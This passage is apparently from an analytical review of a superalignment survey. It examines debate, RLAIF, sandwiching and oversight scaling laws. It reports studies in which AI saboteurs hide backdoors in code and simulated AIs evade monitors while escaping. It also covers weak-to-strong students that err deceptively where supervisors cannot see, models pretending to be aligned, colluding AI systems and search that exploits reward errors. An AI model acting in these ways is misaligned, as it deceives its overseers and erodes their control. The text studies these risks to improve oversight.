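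Their results are more favourable to debate when the AI chooses its own side, as it would in training. A lone consultant who chose the wrong answer convinced the judge about as often as one who chose correctly. When the consultant faced an opponent, the judge caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected some right ones. Training on verdicts from debates would therefore be less likely to reinforce a model's mistakes. However, neither team trained its debaters by having them debate, and the theory's claims apply to debaters that have trained until neither can improve.

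Kim and colleagues also write that discussion among several copies of a model "has proven effective" for mathematics and factual questions. But Kenton and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Huang and colleagues found such discussion no better for reasoning than a majority vote over the same number of answers.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) considers a case in which Bob, unlike in the prime-counting example, doesn't know which part of Alice's argument is wrong. Alice claims that a huge number is prime, when it is actually the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know that one of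 these statements is false, but neither can tell which. Bob therefore can't pick the right range to challenge, and Alice will probably win.

This is the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has arisen on its own in earlier debate experiments. One solution, doubly-efficient debate, requires debaters to write out the whole argument in a form people can check, which loses the advantage of following a single path.

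In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, Alice still breaks the claim into parts, but Bob now gives each part a probability of being true. Alice chooses a part to examine further and says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right. Alice earns points by correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors, and human judgment settles the last round. Suppose one of ten parts is false and nobody can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's figure is off by only 10 percentage points. If Alice splits that part in the same way, the error falls to about one point, so hiding the flaw no longer helps her.

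However, Bob can use the same caution against a true argument. An honest Alice is sure of winning only if the argument is stable, meaning that if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that claim, so ρ is 4. For a proof with 100 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 100, and the method loses most of its advantage. When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true. This failure is safe, but it could rule out a lot of mathematics.

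Another limit is Bob's workload, which grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split. That factor is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten. The paper is purely theoretical and includes no experiments. The definition of stability in an earlier preprint caused an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

### Reinforcement learning from AI feedback

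RLAIF keeps the machinery of RLHF but has an AI system choose the better of two answers. Developers fit a reward model to those choices with the same loss function as in RLHF, then train the main model to maximize

r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

Here r(x, y) is the reward for giving answer y to prompt x, π(y | x) is the probability that the model now gives that answer, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives it. If training makes an answer ten times more likely, the penalty is about 2.3β. The penalty keeps the model's answers close to the kind that the reward model learned to judge. Kim and colleagues include another term that preserves the model's ability to predict ordinary text. They also describe a variant, direct RLAIF, that skips the reward model and takes scores directly from an AI system, because a reward model goes out of date as the main model's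 answers change.

The best-known version is constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022. As Kim and colleagues describe it, a model first criticizes and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles, and is trained on the revisions. It then goes through reinforcement learning that uses an AI system's preferences instead of people's. People still have a large role, because they write the principles and, as *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* notes, the method starts with a phase of ordinary RLHF.

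In 2024, Sharma and colleagues asked whether the reinforcement learning was worth the extra work. According to Kim and colleagues, Sharma's team found that fine-tuning a model on high-quality answers could beat RLAIF. RLAIF did better only when the base model was strong enough and the AI that gave the feedback differed in ability from the one that wrote the example answers. If the AI giving feedback is the stronger of the two, some of the apparent benefit of feedback may come from using a better model. Developers could get that benefit more simply by having the better model write the examples.

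Developers of the most capable model have no stronger model to evaluate its answers. They could try self-rewarding training, in which a model scores its own answers and learns from the scores. Yuan and colleagues reported in 2024 that this improved both the answers and the scoring. But because the same model writes and scores the answers, it won't penalize errors it can't recognize.

### Sandwiching

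Kim and colleagues describe sandwiching as two nested loops. The non-experts repeat the inner loop until they are satisfied with the model's work. Experts then grade that work, which completes one round of the outer loop. The aim is to maximize the probability that the experts approve, given that the model is capable of the task. Without that condition, a bad result might only mean that the task was too hard for the model. The experts stay out of the inner loop because the experiment tests what non-experts can do without them.

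A diagram in the survey gives scores of 65.6 for an AI system alone, 66.0 for a non-expert alone and 78.0 for the two together, without naming the task. A gain that large means that people did more than accept the model's answers. But the model scored slightly lower than the non-expert, so the scores don't fit the survey's own definition, which requires a model that is better than the non-experts.

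The survey credits the first sandwiching experiment to Bowman and colleagues in 2022, and describes the model only as one of several "large models like GPT-3". According to Kenton and colleagues, Bowman's team replaced the experts with an answer key, and the non-experts worked with a single AI that could argue for whichever answer it chose. Kenton's team also used an answer key, and replaced the non-experts with weaker language models. These substitutions make experiments faster and cheaper, but the answer key limits sandwiching to questions that already have an agreed answer. An expert would still have to grade a treatment plan or a legal brief.

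## Which open problems does the survey name, and how have its answers fared?

Kim and colleagues end their survey with four challenges: supervision that doesn't scale, deceptive behaviour, dependence on costly experts, and the amplification of bias. They give each a short paragraph and no new data. Researchers have since published evidence on all four, some of it in the survey team's own position paper.

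### Oversight as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly oversight weakens as the overseen system pulls ahead. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or resist an adversary, and gave each model a separate rating for each role. The ratings use the Elo system from chess. If the adversary's rating is E_A and the overseer's is E_O, the overseer wins with probability

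1 / (1 + 10^((E_A − E_O)/400))

They then fitted lines showing how both ratings change with general ability. They measured general ability by a model's score on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between chatbots' answers. A 400-point lead means users prefer the stronger model about ten times in eleven. The table gives the overseer's estimated success at that gap.

| Game | Overseer's success | As models become more capable |
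|---|---|---|
| Mafia: five villagers look for one hidden enemy | 13.5% | Both roles improve, villagers faster |
| Debate: a judge chooses between two debaters | 51.7% | Judges improve, debaters barely change |
| Backdoor code: a monitor looks for sabotage in a program | 10.0% | Both roles improve, saboteurs faster |
| Wargame: a monitor tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% | Monitors improve, escapers barely change |

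An accuracy of 51.7% is barely better than guessing, which is right half the time. These figures already assume the best available chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. They are also rough, because they come from fitted lines and the adversaries were ordinary models told to misbehave. In the code game, more capable saboteurs did better because more of their backdoors worked, not because the working ones were better hidden.

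None of the survey's four methods uses formal proof checking, a kind of supervision available in mathematics. A proof checker, such as Lean, is a program that tests whether every step of a formally written proof follows from the rules of logic. It doesn't rely on the judgment of a human or a weaker model, and it is just as reliable when the prover is far more capable than any human. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem they meant, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

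In their position paper, Kim and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a mediocre mathematician overseeing an AI that claims to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, and they suggest that even experts might be unable to assess the proof. Although the hypothesis is very hard to prove, it is a poor example of a problem whose solution can't be checked, because an AI can be required to write its proof in a form that a machine can verify. Medical advice, company strategy and harmlessness are better examples, since nobody has a formal definition of success for a checker to apply.

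### Mistakes where the supervisor can't see them

Kim and colleagues worry that a model will deceive people by behaving well where they are watching and badly elsewhere. Their main evidence comes from *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. In that study, Yang, Shen and colleagues used 4,000 correctly labelled examples to train a weak teacher model to recognize harmless answers, then had it label 4,000 more for a stronger student. They also gave some students a second, conflicting goal. In one version, training rewarded the student for harmful choices it was already leaning towards. In a more realistic version, the student also learned from 4,000 examples of helpful answers.

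The second goal made students miss some questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. Yang's "deception score" is the share of these errors that occur on questions where the strong model knows the answer and the teacher doesn't. A model counts as knowing an answer if, after training on correct labels, it gives the right choice a probability of at least 75%.

When the models were trained as reward models, the scores were all around 0.2 or higher, and some passed 0.5, especially with the smallest teacher. The scores rose as the gap between teacher and student widened. Part of that rise is automatic, because a stronger student knows more that its teacher doesn't. But in the case that Yang and colleagues plotted, the score grew faster than this extra knowledge did. Passing the labels through a model of intermediate strength lowered the score but didn't remove the problem.

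"Deception" is a strong word for this, because the score records only where errors fall, and a student can make those errors without intending to mislead. A teacher's labels are least reliable on questions beyond its ability, so they influence the student least there, and a competing goal can more easily determine the student's answers. Yang and colleagues tried keeping only labels that were correct and confident, which didn't help. But that filter also removes every example of the questions beyond the teacher's ability, so the student still gets little guidance on them. Under either explanation, a supervisor who inspects only what they understand will miss these errors.

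### Experts, money and biased judges

Kim and colleagues write that sandwiching and debate both rely heavily on experts. This is true of sandwiching, where experts grade the result, but it is an odd criticism of debate, which is meant to let a non-expert judge an expert's claims. Oversight would still take considerable resources if laypeople replaced experts.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, paid 106 freelancers to assess a chatbot's answers to 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They asked the freelancers to spend about 20 minutes researching each question online. Paying them $17.50 a question cost roughly $89,000 before bonuses, and experts still had to write or verify the questions. The chatbot was right 75% of the time. The freelancers were right 74% of the time, or 73% if they also received a list of points to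 research, written by the same chatbot. They would have done slightly better by accepting every answer. A later group, given clearer instructions and $15 for each correct answer, did about as well.

An earlier experiment by the same team had 192 people question a chatbot freely. They scored 55% alone and 71% after the conversation, again below the chatbot's 75%. Half of them first read arguments for both answers, a kind of one-round debate. This made no significant difference overall, but it made people more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, and those are the errors oversight is meant to catch.

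Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the data from Bowman's sandwiching experiment, the survey's main evidence that people and a model together can outperform either alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Much of the benefit could have come from people simply answering when they knew the answer and trusting the model otherwise. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't.

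In Recchia's second study, people also became more confident in the chatbot's answers after doing their own research, even when the answers were wrong. This is a bias in human judges, whereas the survey's fourth challenge concerns bias that an AI rater passes on to the model it trains. In an experiment closer to that problem, reported in the position paper, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned three models on correct labels, then trained each further on its own answers, ranked by the probability the model assigned them. On true-or-false questions about stories, the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 61.6% to 53.7% and the 3-billion one from 54.3% to 47.0%, while the smallest stayed near 50%, which is chance. Ranking answers by confidence is a crude form of AI feedback, so better versions might avoid the drop. The experiment also doesn't measure cultural bias, which the survey mentions as a particular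 concern.

### Do the methods fail together?

A developer might hope to cover each method's weaknesses by using several at once. If ten safeguards each failed 10% of the time and their failures were independent, all ten would fail together only once in ten billion cases. If they always failed in the same cases, using ten would be no better than using one. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* uses this arithmetic to motivate a comparison of seven alignment techniques, including three of the survey's four methods, against seven conditions that might defeat them.

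| Condition | AI feedback and weak-to-strong | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't pay the extra cost of safety | Not vulnerable | Unclear |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Models pretend to be aligned from early in training | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
| AI systems collude | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, causes wider misbehaviour | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
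| Judging work isn't much easier than doing it | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have identical entries, so on this analysis combining them adds little protection. Debate adds some, because a good opponent could expose a model that is only pretending. But debate's entry is generous, since it relies on theoretical results in which honest debaters win, and a pretending model might well collude with its opponent.

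These entries are all judgments, which the paper calls exploratory. Its most useful suggestion is to combine debate with representation engineering, which finds and alters the internal patterns a network uses for concepts such as honesty. Together they would cover every condition except poor generalization. The survey's taxonomy leaves out interpretability, which includes representation engineering.

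### Three directions

One of the three approaches Kim and colleagues propose is more diverse data, which they hope to get by having models with different specialities work together or compete. Competition can reveal weaknesses that a single model would miss, but they note that someone has to filter the results for undesirable behaviour. Filtering requires the same judgment that was already in short supply.

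The survey also describes iterative training between teacher and student, in which a more advanced teacher guides a less capable student, which then becomes the next teacher. This is the reverse of weak-to-strong training, and it's hard to see how it would produce a model better than the original teacher. Yet the survey presents it in the same paragraph as a way to "bootstrap stronger models from weaker supervision signals". The position paper partly fixes this by adding a step in which the weak model's feedback improves the strong model that taught it, though the improvement still depends on how good that feedback is.

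The last proposal is to search over possible alignment strategies with techniques such as Monte Carlo tree search, which explores the promising branches of a decision tree more deeply. Search works very well in Go because the rules determine who has won, but alignment has no such rule. If the score only approximates good behaviour, a powerful search will tend to find strategies that exploit the score's errors, so search makes a trustworthy score more important.

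### A plan in four steps

Kim and colleagues give a fuller answer in their position paper, arguing that superalignment is achievable if two premises hold. The first is that scaling up models and data can produce superhuman capacity, meaning knowledge and skills beyond any person's. The second is that once a model is good enough, moderate gaps between its capacity and its performance can be closed without ground truth (answers known to be correct).

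They add two principles for producing training signals. The step from one model or task to the next should be neither too large, which makes the signals noisy, nor too small, which leaves the early models too far from the target task to learn anything useful about it. The signals should also come from varied sources, including different models and people with different backgrounds. Their proposed training process alternates between competence and conformity to values:

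1. Train a model on tasks somewhat harder than the last ones, using correct answers where people have them and the previous round's answers where they don't.
2. Place the resulting, more capable model in a real or experimental setting and look for harmful behaviour. Earlier models and people then work out what it should have done.
3. Train the model on those safer responses.
4. Measure its capacity and performance, and use the results to set the size of the next step.

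For mathematics, Kim and colleagues imagine a sequence that runs from arithmetic through calculus to the Mordell conjecture, which Gerd Faltings proved in 1983, and finally to the Riemann hypothesis.

This plan sensibly looks for dangerous behaviour while models are still too weak to do much damage. But the second step requires people to recognize harm and know the safe alternative, and both get harder as the model improves. Testing an unaligned model in a "real" setting also seems reckless in the later rounds. The fourth step depends on measurements that nobody can yet make for superhuman systems.

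More rounds also aren't always safer. In Engels and colleagues' model, splitting a large gap into small steps helps when the overseer has the advantage over an equally capable adversary. When the adversary has the advantage, a single step works best, because each extra step is another contest the overseer will probably lose. They also show how risk accumulates over repeated rounds. If each round carried a 10% chance of permanently losing control, the chance of still having control would fall below half after seven rounds.

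### The position paper's experiments

To show the limits of debate, Kim and colleagues varied which model argued honestly, which argued for the wrong answer, and which judged. GPT-4o was the stronger model and GPT-4-Turbo the weaker. The table shows their average results on graduate-level science questions and on questions about stories that the judge couldn't read.

| Honest debater | Dishonest debater | Accuracy, GPT-4-Turbo judging | Accuracy, GPT-4o judging |
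|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 62.19% | 62.68% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o | 60.31% | 57.35% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4-Turbo | 67.47% | 74.37% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 66.51% | 69.06% |

Because the figure fell from 62.19% to 60.31%, they conclude that a stronger dishonest debater can mislead the judge. But each set-up had 300 science items and 94 story items, so a difference of about two points could easily be chance. They also take the results as evidence that humans might be misled, although every judge was a language model.

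They also conclude that a stronger judge matters more than a stronger debater, but their full results suggest that the honest debater matters more. They cite the third row, where the better judge raised accuracy from 67.47% to 74.37%. In the second row, where the dishonest debater was the stronger one, the better judge lowered accuracy from 60.31% to 57.35%. Across the four rows, upgrading the judge changed accuracy by between −3 and +7 points, while upgrading the honest debater, with everything else fixed, raised it by 5 to 12 points.

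The results on the science questions are worse for debate. GPT-4o answered 65% of them correctly without debate. As a judge, it scored lower in three of the four set-ups and reached only 65.75% in the best one.

In a second experiment, the team flipped a share of the labels on two-choice questions and trained models of several sizes on them. With every label flipped, the 7-billion-parameter model fitted its training data perfectly and scored 12.1% on a reading-comprehension test, against 35.0% for the much smaller GPT-2. Kim and colleagues read this as evidence that capable models overfit to a weak supervisor's errors. But a model that gets 87.9% of two-choice questions wrong has learned the opposite task extremely well, and the same model scored 87.2% when trained on correct labels.

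The intermediate results are more relevant to weak-to-strong training, and more encouraging. On science questions with 30% of the labels flipped, the same model scored 82.4%, well above the 70% accuracy of the labels. However, random flips are easier to overcome than a real supervisor's errors, because those tend to follow a pattern that the student can learn.

The evidence for diverse signals is weaker. The paper cites an experiment in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned preferences from a smaller model's labels and scored 256 on a four-part benchmark, while a copy trained on correct labels scored 228. That is a good result for weak-to-strong training, but each model had only one labeller, so the experiment doesn't compare diverse signals with uniform ones.

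### Can gaps close without ground truth?

The whole plan depends on the second premise. Kim and colleagues compare it to teaching multiplication to a student who can already add, and cite research in which models trained on mathematics problems at difficulty levels 1 to 3 learned to solve problems at level 5. This shows that a model can improve on hard problems without seeing their answers in training. But the researchers knew the model had improved because they could check its work against the answers to the level-5 problems. On a task with no answer key or proof checker, a model that had learned to solve the task might look the same as one that had learned to sound convincing.

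The premise is also narrower than the plan needs. Its formal statement covers a model whose capacity exceeds a human's but whose performance is still below human level. People can often check work at that level, but checking gets difficult once the model's performance passes theirs. The authors also don't define a "moderate" gap, and if it means one that can be closed without ground truth, the premise is true by definition.

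### Replies to the critics

Some critics hold that superalignment is impossible, because people can't supervise a system that outperforms them. Kim and colleagues reply that a good approximation of the true standard may be enough, and that delay would leave people unprepared if superintelligence arrived. The second point is a reason to do the research but doesn't show that it will succeed.

Others think the work is unnecessary, either because alignment will emerge as models become more intelligent or because ordinary alignment methods will be enough. Kim and colleagues reply that a model can know what people value without acting on it, and that some failures get worse with scale. They add that ordinary methods depend on a human who can provide or verify the training signal. This last reply is the most convincing, and the errors that Yang's team found in students with weak teachers support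 it.

Kim and colleagues offer three substitutes for ground truth in response to the objection that success could never be verified. Developers can test a system in simplified environments, extrapolate from how smaller models behave on easier tasks, or ask a panel of experts to review its work. Simplified tests help only as far as behaviour carries over to the real setting, and a trend seen in smaller models can break where nobody can check it. The panel's score would be the average of its members' scores. Averaging cancels mistakes that differ between reviewers, but not mistakes they all make, such as trusting a system because it is usually right.
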